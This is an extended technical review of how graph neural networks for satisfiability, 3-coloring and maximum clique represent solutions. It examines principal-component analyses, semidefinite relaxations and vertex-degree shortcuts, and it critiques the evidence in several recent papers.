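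Rounding turns the vectors back into truth values. One method makes a variable True if its inner product with y₀ is positive. Here both inner products are negative, so x₁ and x₂ become False, which satisfies two clauses. Another method draws a random line through the origin and makes a variable True if its vector lies on the same side as y₀. The line always separates one of the three vectors from the other two, and each of the three possible results satisfies two clauses. For MAX-SAT problems with at most two literals per clause, random rounding satisfies on average at least 87.8 percent as many clauses as the best assignment.

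If we remove the clause ¬x₂, the formula becomes satisfiable. The best arrangement now has y₂ equal to y₀ and y₁ pointing the opposite way, and the sum is 2, the number of clauses. In this small case, the vectors form two opposite clusters when the formula is satisfiable and spread out when it is contradictory. NeuroSAT's literals likewise form two separate clusters once the network has found a solution.

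### Evidence for the relaxation account

Hůla and colleagues used a simplified NeuroSAT whose embeddings have 16 entries and start from random values. They removed the layer that computes the votes, divided each formula's literals into two clusters, and predicted "satisfiable" when a standard measure of the clusters' separation exceeded a threshold. This matched the full network's accuracy of 85 percent, so the clusters contain about as much information about satisfiability as the votes do.

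They also averaged the embeddings of true literals and of false literals separately over many solved formulas. The literals of each formula lay close to the average for their own truth value and far from the other average. The network thus has one region for true literals and another for false ones, and both stay the same across formulas. This agrees with Shoham and colleagues' finding that a single PC1 can separate the two for a whole dataset.

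Distance from these averages was a useful measure of confidence. When a run failed, Hůla and colleagues fixed the variables whose embeddings lay close to one of the averages, simplified the formula and ran the network again. With 16 random starts and this extra pass, they solved 94 percent of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, against 89 percent from 32 starts without it and 80 percent from one start. Shoham and colleagues also read a variable's position as confidence, but they explain it by the variable's support.

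The most direct evidence comes from a test on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. After each round, Hůla and colleagues centered the embeddings of the positive literals, scaled them to length 1 and calculated the sum the semidefinite program maximizes. For y₀ they used the average embedding of a true literal. The sum rose over the rounds but stayed below the value a dedicated solver reached.

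The sum could rise even if the network doesn't optimize it. If every variable's vector equals y₀ or −y₀, the sum is the number of satisfied clauses. NeuroSAT's embeddings come close to this case because they lie mostly along one direction. The sum would also rise for WalkSAT if we wrote its assignments as vectors this way, because it satisfies more clauses as it runs.

Hůla and colleagues suspected that a poor estimate of y₀ caused part of the gap. When they passed the network's final vectors to a solver for further optimization, most gaps closed, and in the example they plot, the inner products with y₀ changed most. That most gaps closed is weak evidence, since a solver can also reach a good value from random vectors. The larger change in the inner products with y₀ is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the variables were already well positioned relative to one another in that example.

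In the networks that Mojžíšek and colleagues trained, the number of unsatisfied clauses follows a similar course, falling steeply in the early rounds and then more slowly, with occasional increases. They regard this as typical of iterative optimization, but it is also typical of local search. They propose reading each update as a step of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces an objective fastest, but they have not yet derived the update equations from such an objective.

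The networks don't optimize exactly the semidefinite program. That program is convex, so it has no local optima where a solver could get stuck, but the networks do get stuck and can reach different results from different random starts. Hůla and colleagues also trained a network directly on a related objective for clauses of any length. It classified about 73 percent of formulas correctly, compared with 85 percent for the network trained on satisfiability labels.

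### Where the accounts meet and how to separate them

That related objective connects the relaxation to support. Let t be a variable's inner product with y₀, which runs from −1 for clearly False to 1 for clearly True, and let the negated literal have the value −t. The penalty for a formula is the sum over its clauses of

(1 − t_a)/2 · (1 − t_b)/2 · (1 − t_c)/2,

where a, b and c are the literals of the clause. The product is 1 if all three are clearly false and 0 if at least one is clearly true.

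A small increase in t_a reduces the penalty by half the product of the other two factors. If all the variables have definite values, that product is 1 when b and c are both false and 0 otherwise. Each clause that a variable supports therefore pulls it towards its current value with a strength of 1/2. Each unsatisfied clause that contains the variable pulls it the other way with the same strength. The net pull towards the current value is

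(support − make count)/2.

In the state of G shown above, the pull is −1/2 for x₁ and x₄, 1/2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. Gradient descent would push x₁ and x₄ towards new values at the same time, while WalkSAT would flip one of them. In a solved formula, the make count is 0, so the pull is half the support. We would then expect variables with more support to lie farther from zero even if the network is a continuous optimizer that never computes support as a separate step.

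This pull is the kind of score suggested earlier for failed runs, which weighs support against unsatisfied clauses. It gives every clause equal weight, so it doesn't fully explain why adding one clause moved three backbone variables towards zero.

In both accounts, NeuroSAT looks for an assignment with few unsatisfied clauses, represents truth along a shared direction and keeps uncertain variables near the middle. The accounts differ in what the network has to store. In the pseudocode, the current assignment is enough, because it determines the support of every variable. In a relaxation, two states with the same truth values but different distances from zero can develop differently, because the distances reflect progress toward flips that haven't happened yet.

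Mojžíšek and colleagues trained a version of their network that periodically rounds its state to truth values and continues from the rounded assignment. On formulas with 100 variables, it made 76 percent of decisions correctly with six periods of 50 rounds, but only 69 percent with 15 periods of 20. Both settings use 300 rounds in total, so more frequent rounding seems to destroy useful information. However, the procedure also draws values at random between periods, and this noise could have caused the drop in accuracy.

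The same test on NeuroSAT would need no new training. Researchers could stop a run at round 100, replace each literal's embedding and LSTM vector with the average for its truth value, reset the clauses in a similar way and let the network continue. If the network needs only the assignment, it could recompute support from neighboring clauses within a round or two and continue almost as before. If it lost many rounds of progress or solved fewer formulas, the distances must have held more information than the pseudocode includes. As a control, researchers could reset the vectors once the network has reached a solution. If it then lost the solution, the unfamiliar vectors themselves would probably be the cause.

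## A 3-coloring network: a triangle in two components

NeuroSAT assigns each variable one of two values, and the sign of one component is enough to record which. A network that colors graphs with three colors must separate three classes of vertices, which takes two components. Shoham and colleagues report that the embeddings of the coloring network GNN-GCP form a triangle in the plane of PC1 and PC2 whenever the network finds a legal coloring, meaning one without conflicts (edges whose two ends have the same color).

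### How GNN-GCP works

Lemos, Prates and colleagues (2019) introduced GNN-GCP in *Graph Colouring Meets Deep Learning*. It answers yes or no to the question of whether C colors are enough for a given graph. It has one node for each vertex and one for each color, all with embeddings of 64 entries. One round computes

V(t+1), V_h(t+1) = V_u( V_h(t), A·V(t), J·C_msg(C(t)) )

C(t+1), C_h(t+1) = C_u( C_h(t), Jᵀ·V_msg(V(t)) )

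V holds the vertex embeddings and C holds the color embeddings. A records which vertices are adjacent, and every entry of J is 1. As in NeuroSAT, V_u and C_u are LSTMs, and after the last round (the 32nd in training) the network averages the vertices' votes.

Because every entry of J is 1, all vertices receive the same message from the color nodes, so the colors' random starting vectors can't make one vertex red and another blue. All vertices also start from the same learned vector, so any difference between two vertices must come from the graph.

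Lemos and colleagues trained the network on pairs of graphs with 40 to 60 vertices. The graphs in each pair differ by one edge, which makes the second impossible to color with C colors. The trained network gave the right answer 82 percent of the time. Shoham and colleagues say the network was trained only on 3-coloring, with 4,096 graphs. But according to Lemos and colleagues, C ranged from 3 to 7, the training set had 65,536 graphs, and a test set had 4,096. Unless Shoham and colleagues received weights from a different training run, the network they studied was not specialized for three colors.

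To get a coloring, both groups divide the vertex embeddings into C clusters with k-means and give each cluster a color. This rarely produces a legal coloring. Lemos and colleagues obtained one for 3 of 1,024 graphs that the network had correctly judged colorable. Shoham and colleagues succeeded on about 5 percent of the colorable graphs, using three colors and checking the clusters after each of up to 150 rounds.

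The architecture makes some of these failures unavoidable, because message passing gives interchangeable vertices the same embedding. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for the Graph Coloring Problem* that two such vertices always get the same color, which causes a conflict if they are adjacent. GNN-GCP therefore can't color a graph that contains a triangle with no edges to other vertices, or a pair of vertices connected only to each other. A random graph with 1,000 vertices and 1,000 edges contains about 18 such pairs on average, so the network has practically no chance of coloring it, although simple algorithms can do so easily.

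### Support for a color

The support of a vertex is the smaller of its neighbor counts in the two other color classes. This is the number of conflicts the vertex would have if it switched to the better of the other two colors. Alon and Kahale used the idea in a 1994 algorithm for coloring random graphs. Shoham and colleagues illustrate support with three vertices, each with eight neighbors, from one successful run.

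| Neighbors in the two other classes | Support | Position in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | Near a corner of the triangle |
| 7 and 1 | 1 | Near the center |
| 8 and 0 | 0 | Near the center |

The third vertex can switch without conflict to the color that none of its neighbors has. The first vertex would have four conflicts whichever color it switched to.

A network could arrange vertices by support without counting anything. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be vectors of length 1 that point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. They add up to zero, and the inner product of any two is −1/2. Suppose that each neighbor of a vertex sits at the corner for its color, and that an update pushes the vertex directly away from all of them, to x = −Σ x_u. If the vertex has the first color, with k neighbors in its own class and a and b in the others, then

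x·u₁ − x·u₂ = (3/2)(a − k) and x·u₁ − x·u₃ = (3/2)(b − k).

The smaller of these differences measures how clearly the vertex favors its own corner over the next best one. It equals 3/2 times the support minus the number of conflicts, which gives 6, 1.5 and 0 for the three vertices in the table. A vertex with a support of 0 ends up equally close to two corners, which is correct because either color would work. The pull on a variable in the relaxation of satisfiability had the same form.

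### How the runs were chosen

Shoham and colleagues picked the size and density of each graph at random and ran the network on it until they had 50 successes and 50 failures on random graphs. They then did the same with planted graphs. At a success rate of 5 percent, it takes about 1,000 colorable graphs to collect 50 successes but only about 50 to collect the failures. The successes are therefore probably much easier graphs than the failures, and Shoham and colleagues don't report how the two groups compare in size and density.

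Some of the failed random graphs may have no 3-coloring at all. Shoham and colleagues used densities of 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 edges per vertex, all of which they place below a colorability threshold of 4.69. But each edge rules out about a third of all colorings, so a graph with n vertices and cn edges has roughly 3ⁿ(2/3)^(cn) legal colorings on average, which shrinks towards zero as n grows once c exceeds ln 3 / ln 1.5, about 2.71. The 4.69 must refer to the average degree, which is twice the number of edges per vertex. If the graphs had the densities the paper describes, almost none at the upper four densities were colorable, and the uncolorable ones could only have been counted as failures. If the paper's densities are really average degrees, they are all below the threshold and this problem does not arise.

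### How much of the triangle follows from success

Shoham and colleagues found the triangle in all 100 successes and in none of the failures. It appeared partway through a run, with three branches reaching from the center towards the corners, and later rounds made only small adjustments. They consider the triangle the key difference between success and failure. But they counted a run as successful only if k-means found three clusters that gave a legal coloring, and any three clusters would already produce most of this picture.

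Suppose the clusters contain shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the vertices and have means μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃. The overall mean is m = p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + p₃μ₃, and since the shares add up to 1,

p₁(μ₁ − m) + p₂(μ₂ − m) + p₃(μ₃ − m) = 0.

Any two of the centered means therefore determine the third, so all three lie in a plane however many entries the embeddings have. They form the corners of a triangle unless they fall on one line.

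PCA is also likely to find this plane. K-means chooses clusters to minimize the squared distances between points and their cluster means, which is the same as maximizing the variance between clusters. For three clusters, all of that variance lies in the plane of their means, so it can't exceed the variance along PC1 and PC2 together. The two methods therefore tend to find the same plane, and where k-means finds three well-separated clusters, a plot of PC1 and PC2 should show them.

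The plot doesn't establish that the embeddings are nearly two-dimensional. Suppose three equal clusters have means 120 degrees apart at a distance of 1 from the center, and the vertices scatter around them with a total variance of 1, spread evenly over the 64 entries. PC1 and PC2 then explain only 52 percent of the variance. But the scatter in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1/8, and the boundary between two clusters is 0.87 from their means, so k-means would still almost never misplace a vertex. Shoham and colleagues describe the failed embeddings as high-dimensional and the successful ones as low-dimensional, but they give no explained variance for either.

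The absence of triangles among the failures is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the definition of success. One conflicting edge makes a run fail, so a run could produce three clear clusters and still fail. Either the failures included no such cases, or some triangles went unrecognized. Shoham and colleagues don't say what counts as a triangle or whether anyone judged the plots without knowing the outcome.

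Earlier results from Lemos and colleagues suggest a gradual change. They plotted the first two components for three graphs that need four colors. As a measure of cluster separation rose from 0.29 to 0.39 and then 0.44, the share of pairs within a cluster that were in conflict fell from 28.9 percent to 19.2 and then 7.9 percent. Over all 1,024 graphs, the network's confidence that a coloring exists had a rank correlation of −0.6 with this share.

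The centered means of four clusters span up to three dimensions. If the network works the same way for any number of colors, successful 4-colorings should form a tetrahedron in the first three components. The clusters alone would again produce most of that shape, so we would also need to look at how vertices spread between the tetrahedron's center and its corners. Likewise, the branches are the part of the 3-color plots that a successful coloring doesn't guarantee.

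### Confidence and conflicts

To explain the branches, Shoham and colleagues define the confidence of a vertex v as its average distance from its neighbors in the 64-dimensional space:

conf(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ ‖x_v − x_u‖,

where N(v) is the set of neighbors and the sum runs over them. They then examine edges whose two ends both have low confidence and support (below the 20th percentile) or high confidence and support (above the 70th). The table also gives two rank correlations, as percentages. Except for the correlation with the round number, the values are averages over all rounds.

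| Measure | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in conflict, both ends low | 82% | 93% |
| Edges in conflict, both ends high | 26% | 38% |
| Correlation of support with confidence | 84% | 93% |
| Correlation of round number with average neighbor distance | 86% | 76% |

Shoham and colleagues conclude that the network first settles the colors of the high-confidence vertices, which then act as anchors for the rest. The conflict rates give this conclusion limited support. A vertex has low confidence if it lies close to its neighbors, and k-means gives the same color to vertices that lie close together. Edges between low-confidence vertices would therefore often be in conflict even if the network had learned nothing about coloring.

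The conflict rate for high-confidence vertices in successful runs is only a little better than chance, since random colors would put about a third of edges in conflict. The average includes early rounds, and the rate must be zero in the last round of a successful run, so the anchors may have settled at some point. Researchers could test this by recording when each vertex last changed its cluster and checking whether vertices with high early confidence stopped changing first.

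All vertices start with the same embedding, so every distance begins at zero and has to grow at first, including the distances between neighbors. The network separates neighbors in particular only if their distances grow faster than those between non-adjacent vertices. Shoham and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Whether degree explains the correlation

A vertex with more neighbors usually has more support, since support can be as large as half the degree. After one round, a vertex's embedding already reflects its degree and nothing else about the graph's structure. Averaging the distances keeps the number of neighbors from raising confidence directly, but a vertex that sums more messages may still end up farther from its neighbors.

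In a planted graph with 45 vertices, where each edge between classes is present with probability 0.3, we estimate that the correlation between a vertex's degree and its support under the planted coloring is about 0.84. The correlation is about 0.80 in sparse random graphs with an average degree of 4, if neighbors fall evenly into the other two classes, and it approaches 0.86 in dense graphs. A confidence score based only on degree could therefore match the 84 percent reported for successful runs.

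However, the correlations in the paper are probably not ordinary correlations across vertices. Shoham and colleagues report 97 percent for failures on graphs with a density below 2.5. Many vertices in such graphs have the same support, and these ties limit how high a rank correlation can be. Even if vertices with more support always had higher confidence, the correlation could reach only about 0.9 at a density of 1 and 0.95 at a density of 2. Conflicts usually lower this limit, because they leave fewer neighbors in the other classes.

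The paper mentions averaging over vertices as well as over graphs and rounds. One possible explanation is that Shoham and colleagues averaged the confidence of all vertices with the same support before ranking. These averages can be perfectly ordered even when individual vertices vary widely. Since average degree also rises with support, a score based on degree alone could then come close to 100 percent.

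The paper's only evidence that separates support from degree is the three vertices of degree 8, which lie in the expected order but come from a single plot. Computing the correlation separately for vertices of each degree, in every run, would settle the question.

### Why failures have the higher correlation

Shoham and colleagues attribute the higher correlation in failed runs to the number of dimensions. In those runs, the embeddings can move freely through the 64-dimensional space, so distances can follow support closely, but k-means can't extract a legal coloring. The triangle restricts movement, which weakens the correlation and makes the coloring readable. This explanation is plausible because vertices with supports of 4, 6 and 8 might all end up at the same corner, where small random differences determine their order. To test it, one would measure the explained variance in each round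 and check whether the correlation falls as that variance rises.

Conflicts could produce the same difference. Suppose the three clusters are tight and each is a distance D from the other two. A vertex's confidence is then D times the share of its neighbors in other clusters. A vertex with four neighbors, two in each of the other classes, has a support of 2 and a confidence of D. If two of its neighbors are in its own class and one is in each of the others, its support is 1 and its confidence is D/2. If all four are in its own class, both are 0. Support and confidence rise together because both depend on the same clusters. In a legal coloring, no neighbors share a cluster, so every vertex has a confidence of D and this source of correlation disappears. Failed runs have more conflicts, which should raise their correlation even if the number of dimensions is the same.

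Successful runs are also shorter, because they end at the first legal coloring, while failed runs continue to round 150. The averages for failures therefore include more late rounds. Differences in density are a less likely explanation for the gap, because Shoham and colleagues report it in both sparse graphs (97 against 88 percent) and dense ones (93 against 88 percent).

Because GNN-GCP's color nodes start from random vectors, researchers could compare successful and failed runs on the same graph, round by round, which is not possible with NeuroSAT.

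### The semidefinite program for coloring

Shoham and colleagues see a striking similarity between the triangle and a semidefinite program for coloring, which replaces colors with vectors in the way that the relaxation of satisfiability replaces truth values. In *Approximate Graph Coloring by Semidefinite Programming*, Karger, Motwani and Sudan give every vertex a vector of length 1 and require

v_i · v_j ≤ −1/(k − 1) for every edge between i and j,

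where k is the number of colors. For three colors the limit is −1/2, so adjacent vertices must be at least 120 degrees apart. Any legal 3-coloring satisfies this if each color gets one corner of an equilateral triangle. (The appendix to the coloring study requires a product of exactly −1/2 for every pair of vertices, adjacent or not. No four vectors can meet that condition, because the squared length of their sum would be 4 − 6 = −2.)

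The program chooses vectors to minimize the largest product on any edge, and the best solution is not always a triangle. A ring of five vertices needs three colors, but its best solution places neighbors 144 degrees apart, with a product of −0.81, so the five vectors point in five different directions.

If the graph contains three mutually adjacent vertices, their vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ must form a triangle, exactly 120 degrees apart, because three vectors can't all be farther apart than that. Suppose another vertex v is adjacent to the first two. Its vector's inner products with u₁ and u₂ are at most −1/2 each, and u₁ + u₂ = −u₃, so its inner product with u₃ is at least 1, which is possible only if the vector equals u₃. Vertices fixed in this way can then fix others.

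In the planted graphs that Shoham and colleagues used, this process should reach almost every vertex, even with 45 vertices and an edge probability of 0.3. *The Lovász Theta Function for Recovering Planted Clique Covers and Graph Colorings* (Hou, Soh and Varvitsiotis, 2023) gives a more general proof, but it guarantees a unique solution for three equal classes only when more than 99 percent of the possible edges between classes are present. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

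Sparse random graphs contain few groups of three mutually adjacent vertices, so the process usually stops early and the program is less constrained. It can then have solutions even for graphs that have no coloring. *The Lovász Theta Function for Random Regular Graphs and Community Detection* (Banks, Kleinberg and Moore, 2017) shows that for random graphs whose vertices all have the same degree, a closely related program fails to rule out k-colorings well above the density at which they disappear. The program therefore gives a good reason to expect a triangle in the planted graphs, but not in the sparse random ones, where Shoham and colleagues also found it.

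The program and GNN-GCP also differ in how support affects a vertex's position. In the program, one neighbor at each of two corners is enough to fix a vertex at the third, so vertices with supports of 1 and 4 would be in the same place. In GNN-GCP's plot, the vertex with a support of 1 lies near the center, next to the one with a support of 0. The simple update that pushes vertices away from their neighbors fits this plot better, because it makes a vertex's preference for a corner grow with support.

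An equilateral triangle in a PCA plot also doesn't determine the angles between the original vectors. In *Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring*, Le, Zhao and Weber (2026) train a network on known colorings to align vertices of the same color and separate neighbors. They prove that their training objective is lowest when all vertices of one color lie on one line and neighbors are at right angles. The three colors could then have vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which violate the program's 120-degree condition. But PCA subtracts the mean, and if the classes are equally large, this leaves three vectors 120 degrees apart, which appear as an equilateral triangle.

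A better test would measure what the program optimizes. Researchers could center GNN-GCP's vertex embeddings after each round, scale them to length 1 and record the largest inner product on any edge. If the network behaves like a solver for the program, this value should fall over the rounds even in failed runs, and on sparse graphs it should sometimes drop below −1/2, which a triangle can't achieve.

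## Maximum-clique networks: a first component that follows vertex degree

The leading components of NeuroSAT and the coloring network mostly follow quantities that change as the solution changes. *Learning to Rank* (Shoham, Haber and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler result for two maximum-clique networks, in which PC1 orders the vertices by degree. Degree is a useful clue because members of a large clique tend to have more neighbors than other vertices. But a vertex's degree stays fixed as the solution changes, and one round of message passing can compute it without any training, so it is unclear how much of the ranking the networks learned and whether they do better than a program that only counts neighbors.

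### Planted cliques

If we join each pair of n vertices with probability 1/2, then in theory the largest clique has roughly 2 log₂ n vertices when n is large. For n = 1,000 this formula gives about 20, although calculating the expected number of cliques of each size gives about 15. No known fast algorithm reliably finds cliques much larger than log₂ n vertices, half the theoretical size.

Jerrum and Kučera independently proposed an easier version of the problem in the 1990s. They chose k vertices in advance, joined every pair of them and left the other edges random. An algorithm has to find this planted clique. *Planted Dense Subgraphs in Dense Random Graphs Can Be Recovered* (2022) describes a simple method that works whenever k is at least 2 log₂ n. It checks every set of 2 log₂ n vertices and, whenever the set is a clique, collects its members' common neighbors. One of these collections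 will complete the planted clique. But a graph with 1,000 vertices has about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20, so the method is too slow to be practical.

Vertex degree can be a shortcut for finding the clique. In a graph with n vertices, a vertex outside the clique has (n − 1)/2 neighbors on average, and a clique member has (k − 1)/2 more. For n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the degrees is about 16, so members of a 150-vertex clique stand out clearly by degree, while members of a 20-vertex clique hardly stand out at all.

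### Selecting the top vertices or removing the bottom ones

A maximum-clique network gives every vertex a score, and a decoder has to turn the scores into a clique. Shoham and colleagues compare two decoders, both of which also work with degree as the score:

- **Top-k selection** takes the vertices with the highest scores. A plain version simply returns the first k. A checked version goes down the list and accepts a vertex only if it is adjacent to all those accepted so far.
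- **Least-probable removal (LPR)** deletes the vertex with the lowest score, computes new scores for the remaining graph and repeats this until only a clique is left.

Suppose A, B, C and D are all adjacent to one another. A fifth vertex, H, is adjacent to A and to four outer vertices that have no other neighbors.

| Vertex | Degree at the start | Degree without the outer vertices |
|---|---|---|
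| H | 5 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B, C and D | 3 each | 3 each |
| Outer vertices | 1 each | – |

With k = 4 and degree as the score, plain selection returns H, A and two of B, C and D, which is not a clique. Checked selection accepts H and A and then rejects every other vertex. LPR deletes the four outer vertices first. This leaves H with only one neighbor, so after updating the scores, LPR deletes H next and stops at the clique A, B, C, D. If LPR had kept the original degrees, it would have deleted B, C and D before H and ended with H and A.

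Removing vertices also helps in random graphs. With n = 1,000 and k = 48, a clique member has 23.5 extra neighbors on average, or 1.5 standard deviations. If LPR deletes 750 vertices outside the clique, the standard deviation falls to about 8, so the members' lead of about 23.5 neighbors becomes 3 standard deviations. However, LPR is slower, taking on the order of n³ steps compared with n² for top-k selection.

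Shoham and colleagues used these two heuristics to define three ranges of difficulty:

| Range | Clique size, n = 1,000 | Clique size, n = 500 | Heuristics that find the clique at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62 to 1,000 | 71 to 500 | Top-k selection and LPR |
| Medium | 36 to 61 | 26 to 70 | LPR only |
| Hard | 20 to 35 | 15 to 25 | Neither |

The lower limit of 62 is consistent only with the checked version of top-k selection, because only about half of the 62 vertices with the highest degrees would belong to a clique of that size. The limit of 71 for the smaller graphs is odd, since a clique of a given size stands out more when there are fewer other vertices.

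Fast algorithms can also reach part of the hard range. According to *Planted Dense Subgraphs in Dense Random Graphs Can Be Recovered*, polynomial-time algorithms can find cliques of size c√n for any fixed c above zero, though they slow down as c shrinks. For n = 1,000, the upper end of the hard range is about 1.1√n. So degree-based removal begins to fail at the boundary, but other practical methods may still work there.

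### The scattering network

Min, Perlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Can Hybrid Geometric Scattering Networks Help Solve the Maximum Clique Problem?*, introduced the network that Shoham and colleagues mainly report on. Its basic operation is a diffusion step,

P = ½(I + WD⁻¹),

where W is the adjacency matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. Each vertex keeps half of its value and divides the other half equally among its neighbors.

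Repeated averaging tends to make neighboring vertices alike. This is a problem for cliques, because a vertex with many neighbors in the clique can become hard to tell from a member. Min and colleagues therefore added filters that compare different amounts of diffusion:

Ψ_k = P^(2^(k−1)) − P^(2^k).

The first of these filters subtracts the result of two diffusion steps from the result of one, the second subtracts the result of four steps from the result of two, and so on. In every layer, each vertex combines the outputs of these filters and of ordinary averaging filters, using weights that depend on its embedding. A small neural network then turns the embeddings from all layers into one number per vertex, and the program rescales these numbers so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The original network's embeddings have 8 entries, and it has only about 1,000 trainable parameters.

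Training needs no solved examples. It reduces the loss

L(p) = −pᵀWp + β pᵀW̄p,

where p contains the scores and W̄ has a 1 for every pair of vertices that are not adjacent. The first term rewards high scores at both ends of an edge. The second penalizes high scores for two vertices without an edge, and it is zero only if all the vertices with positive scores form a clique. The number β sets the balance between the two.

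This loss favors vertices of high degree from the start. If all scores equal q, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of vertex v is

−2q[(1 + β)d_v − β(n − 1)],

where d_v is the degree of v. Raising the score of the vertex with the highest degree therefore reduces the loss fastest.

### Degree in the first component

Shoham and colleagues trained the network for 100 epochs and computed the principal components of the vertex embeddings in each of its four layers. The first component (PC1) typically accounts for more than 95 percent of the variance. On all the planted graphs, PC1's rank correlation with degree is 1.0 in the first and last layers, and so is its correlation with the network's output scores. A network from an earlier paper, *Erdős Goes Neural*, gave similar results.

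On real networks, the first component follows vertex degree closely but not perfectly. The table gives the correlations for the last layer and the average size of the clique each decoder found, as a share of the largest clique in the graph.

| Dataset | PC1 and degree | PC1 and output | Top-k | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Orkut | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
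| COLLAB | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Twitter | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Facebook | 0.86 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The correlations with degree range from 0.88 to 0.94 in the first layer, so for most datasets they are slightly weaker in the later layers. Shoham and colleagues see these later layers as a possible inefficiency and report that a single layer performed about as well as four. The later layers could also contain useful information besides degree, but a correlation with degree can't detect it.

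The high correlation between PC1 and the output is a stronger result than any such match in NeuroSAT, because it connects the component to the scores that the decoder uses. On planted graphs, the network ranks the vertices by degree, even if its embeddings also contain other information.

### What an untrained network would show

Min and colleagues gave their network three numbers for each vertex: its eccentricity (the distance to the farthest vertex), its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbors that are adjacent), and the logarithm of its degree. Shoham and colleagues left out such features to see what the network learned by itself. They don't state what they used instead. The simplest choice would be the same value for every vertex.

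If every vertex starts with 1, one diffusion step gives vertex v the value

½(1 + Σ 1/d_u),

where the sum runs over its neighbors u. Apart from the constants, this is the sum of the neighbors' inverse degrees. The graph with edges A–B, B–C, B–D and C–D, which served as the first example of message passing, shows what happens:

| Vertex | Degree | Start | One step | Two steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
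| A | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| C and D | 2 each | 1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1 |

After one step of diffusion, the vertices' values rank them by degree. In the limit, the values are exactly proportional to degree, because diffusion leaves values equal to the degrees unchanged. A vertex with value d_v keeps ½d_v and receives ½ from each of its d_v neighbors, which adds up to d_v. The same limit applies to every connected graph.

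In a random graph with 1,000 vertices, even one step is nearly enough. All the degrees are close to 500, so each neighbor contributes about 1/500, and the small differences between neighbors largely cancel. The error for a typical vertex is about half a neighbor, while the standard deviation of the degrees is about 16. The correlation with degree is therefore about 0.999, which rounds to the reported 1.0. Planting a clique from the medium range barely changes this.

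The other filters also give values that rise or fall with degree, so each vertex's embedding depends almost entirely on its degree even if the weights are random. Degrees in a random graph mostly fall between 450 and 550, and a smooth function is close to a straight line over such a narrow range, so PC1 should hold nearly all the variance. An untrained network with a constant input would probably reproduce both main findings for the planted graphs, including the 95 percent. The sign of PC1 is arbitrary, so it couldn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one either.

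An untrained network could still give the lowest scores to the vertices with the highest degrees. Training has to make scores rise with degree, and the gradient of the loss pushes them that way. Training may not need to do much more on these graphs, which would explain why Shoham and colleagues found that performance hardly depended on the training graphs, whether random or structured, easy or hard. They take this as a sign that the network learned a highly transferable concept. Results for an untrained network could show whether it had to learn the concept, but they don't report any.

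The derivation depends on the input. If each vertex had started with a different random number, those numbers would still have been visible after one layer and lowered the correlation. A correlation of 1.0 in the first layer fits much better with an input that is constant or already contains the degree.

With a constant input, the network would also give identical scores to a clique of ten vertices and a connected pair if neither had edges to the rest of the graph. All vertices within each group have the same degree, so diffusion leaves every value at 1, and the averaging filters leave these values unchanged. Counting neighbors would distinguish the two groups. This limitation could matter in real networks, some of which have disconnected parts.

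### Why a perfect ranking by degree isn't enough

Shoham and colleagues trained the network on planted graphs from the medium range and measured the size of the clique it found as a share of the true maximum:

| Range | Top-k | LPR |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 0.55 | 0.55 |

PC1 has a correlation of 1.0 with degree in all three ranges, so the quality of the encoding can't explain the differences. They come from how much degree reveals about the clique. The following estimates are for graphs with 1,000 vertices:

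| Clique size k | Extra neighbors of a clique member | Clique members among the k highest degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (hard) | 13 | About 3 |
| 48 (medium) | 23.5 | About 17 |
| 150 (easy) | 74.5 | About 147 |

With a clique of 48, most of the 48 vertices with the highest degrees are outside the clique, so a network could represent every degree exactly and still be unable to identify the clique from that ranking. Recomputing the scores after each removal uses degree more effectively. With a clique of 27, the members have so few extra neighbors that LPR deletes too many of them before it has removed enough of the other vertices.

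The 0.55 in the hard range also doesn't mean the network found half of the planted clique. In an ordinary random graph with 1,000 vertices, a program that keeps adding any vertex connected to all those already chosen will typically reach a clique of about 10. A clique of that size would score 0.5 if the planted clique had 20 vertices and 0.29 if it had 35.

Shoham and colleagues note that they defined the ranges independently of the networks, and they regard the close match with the networks' performance as validation of the benchmark. But they defined the ranges by the success of top-k selection and LPR, and the networks rank vertices by degree, so combining a network with either decoder should give the same results as the corresponding heuristic. The scores in the table are what we would expect if the network provided no information beyond vertex degree.

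LPR does not need a network on the planted graphs in the medium range, which was chosen so that degree with the same removal rule finds the planted clique at least 90 percent of the time. A network could clearly outperform degree only in the hard range, where this network scores 0.55 with either decoder.

### Real graphs

Averaged over the six real datasets, top-k selection reaches 0.81 and LPR reaches 0.96. LPR has an advantage here that doesn't depend on learning. While a clique of size k is intact, each member has at least k − 1 neighbors, so deleting a vertex with fewer never breaks the clique. Most people in a social network have few connections, so degree-based removal can discard much of the graph without risk to the largest clique. In a random graph where every vertex has about 500 neighbors, this guarantee doesn't help until very late in the removal.

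Shoham and colleagues suggest that future networks could learn richer concepts than degree, such as core number. A vertex has a core number of at least r if it belongs to some part of the graph in which every vertex has at least r neighbors in that part. But the standard way to compute core numbers is to keep deleting the vertex with the lowest degree, which is LPR with degree as the score. The decoder may therefore already provide much of what learning core numbers would add.

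The paper leaves the comparison with classical algorithms to a supplement, so it doesn't give figures for degree and LPR on the real graphs. The paper itself therefore doesn't show whether the network is an improvement on these graphs. Degree and the network's scores differ somewhat there, so either could perform better.

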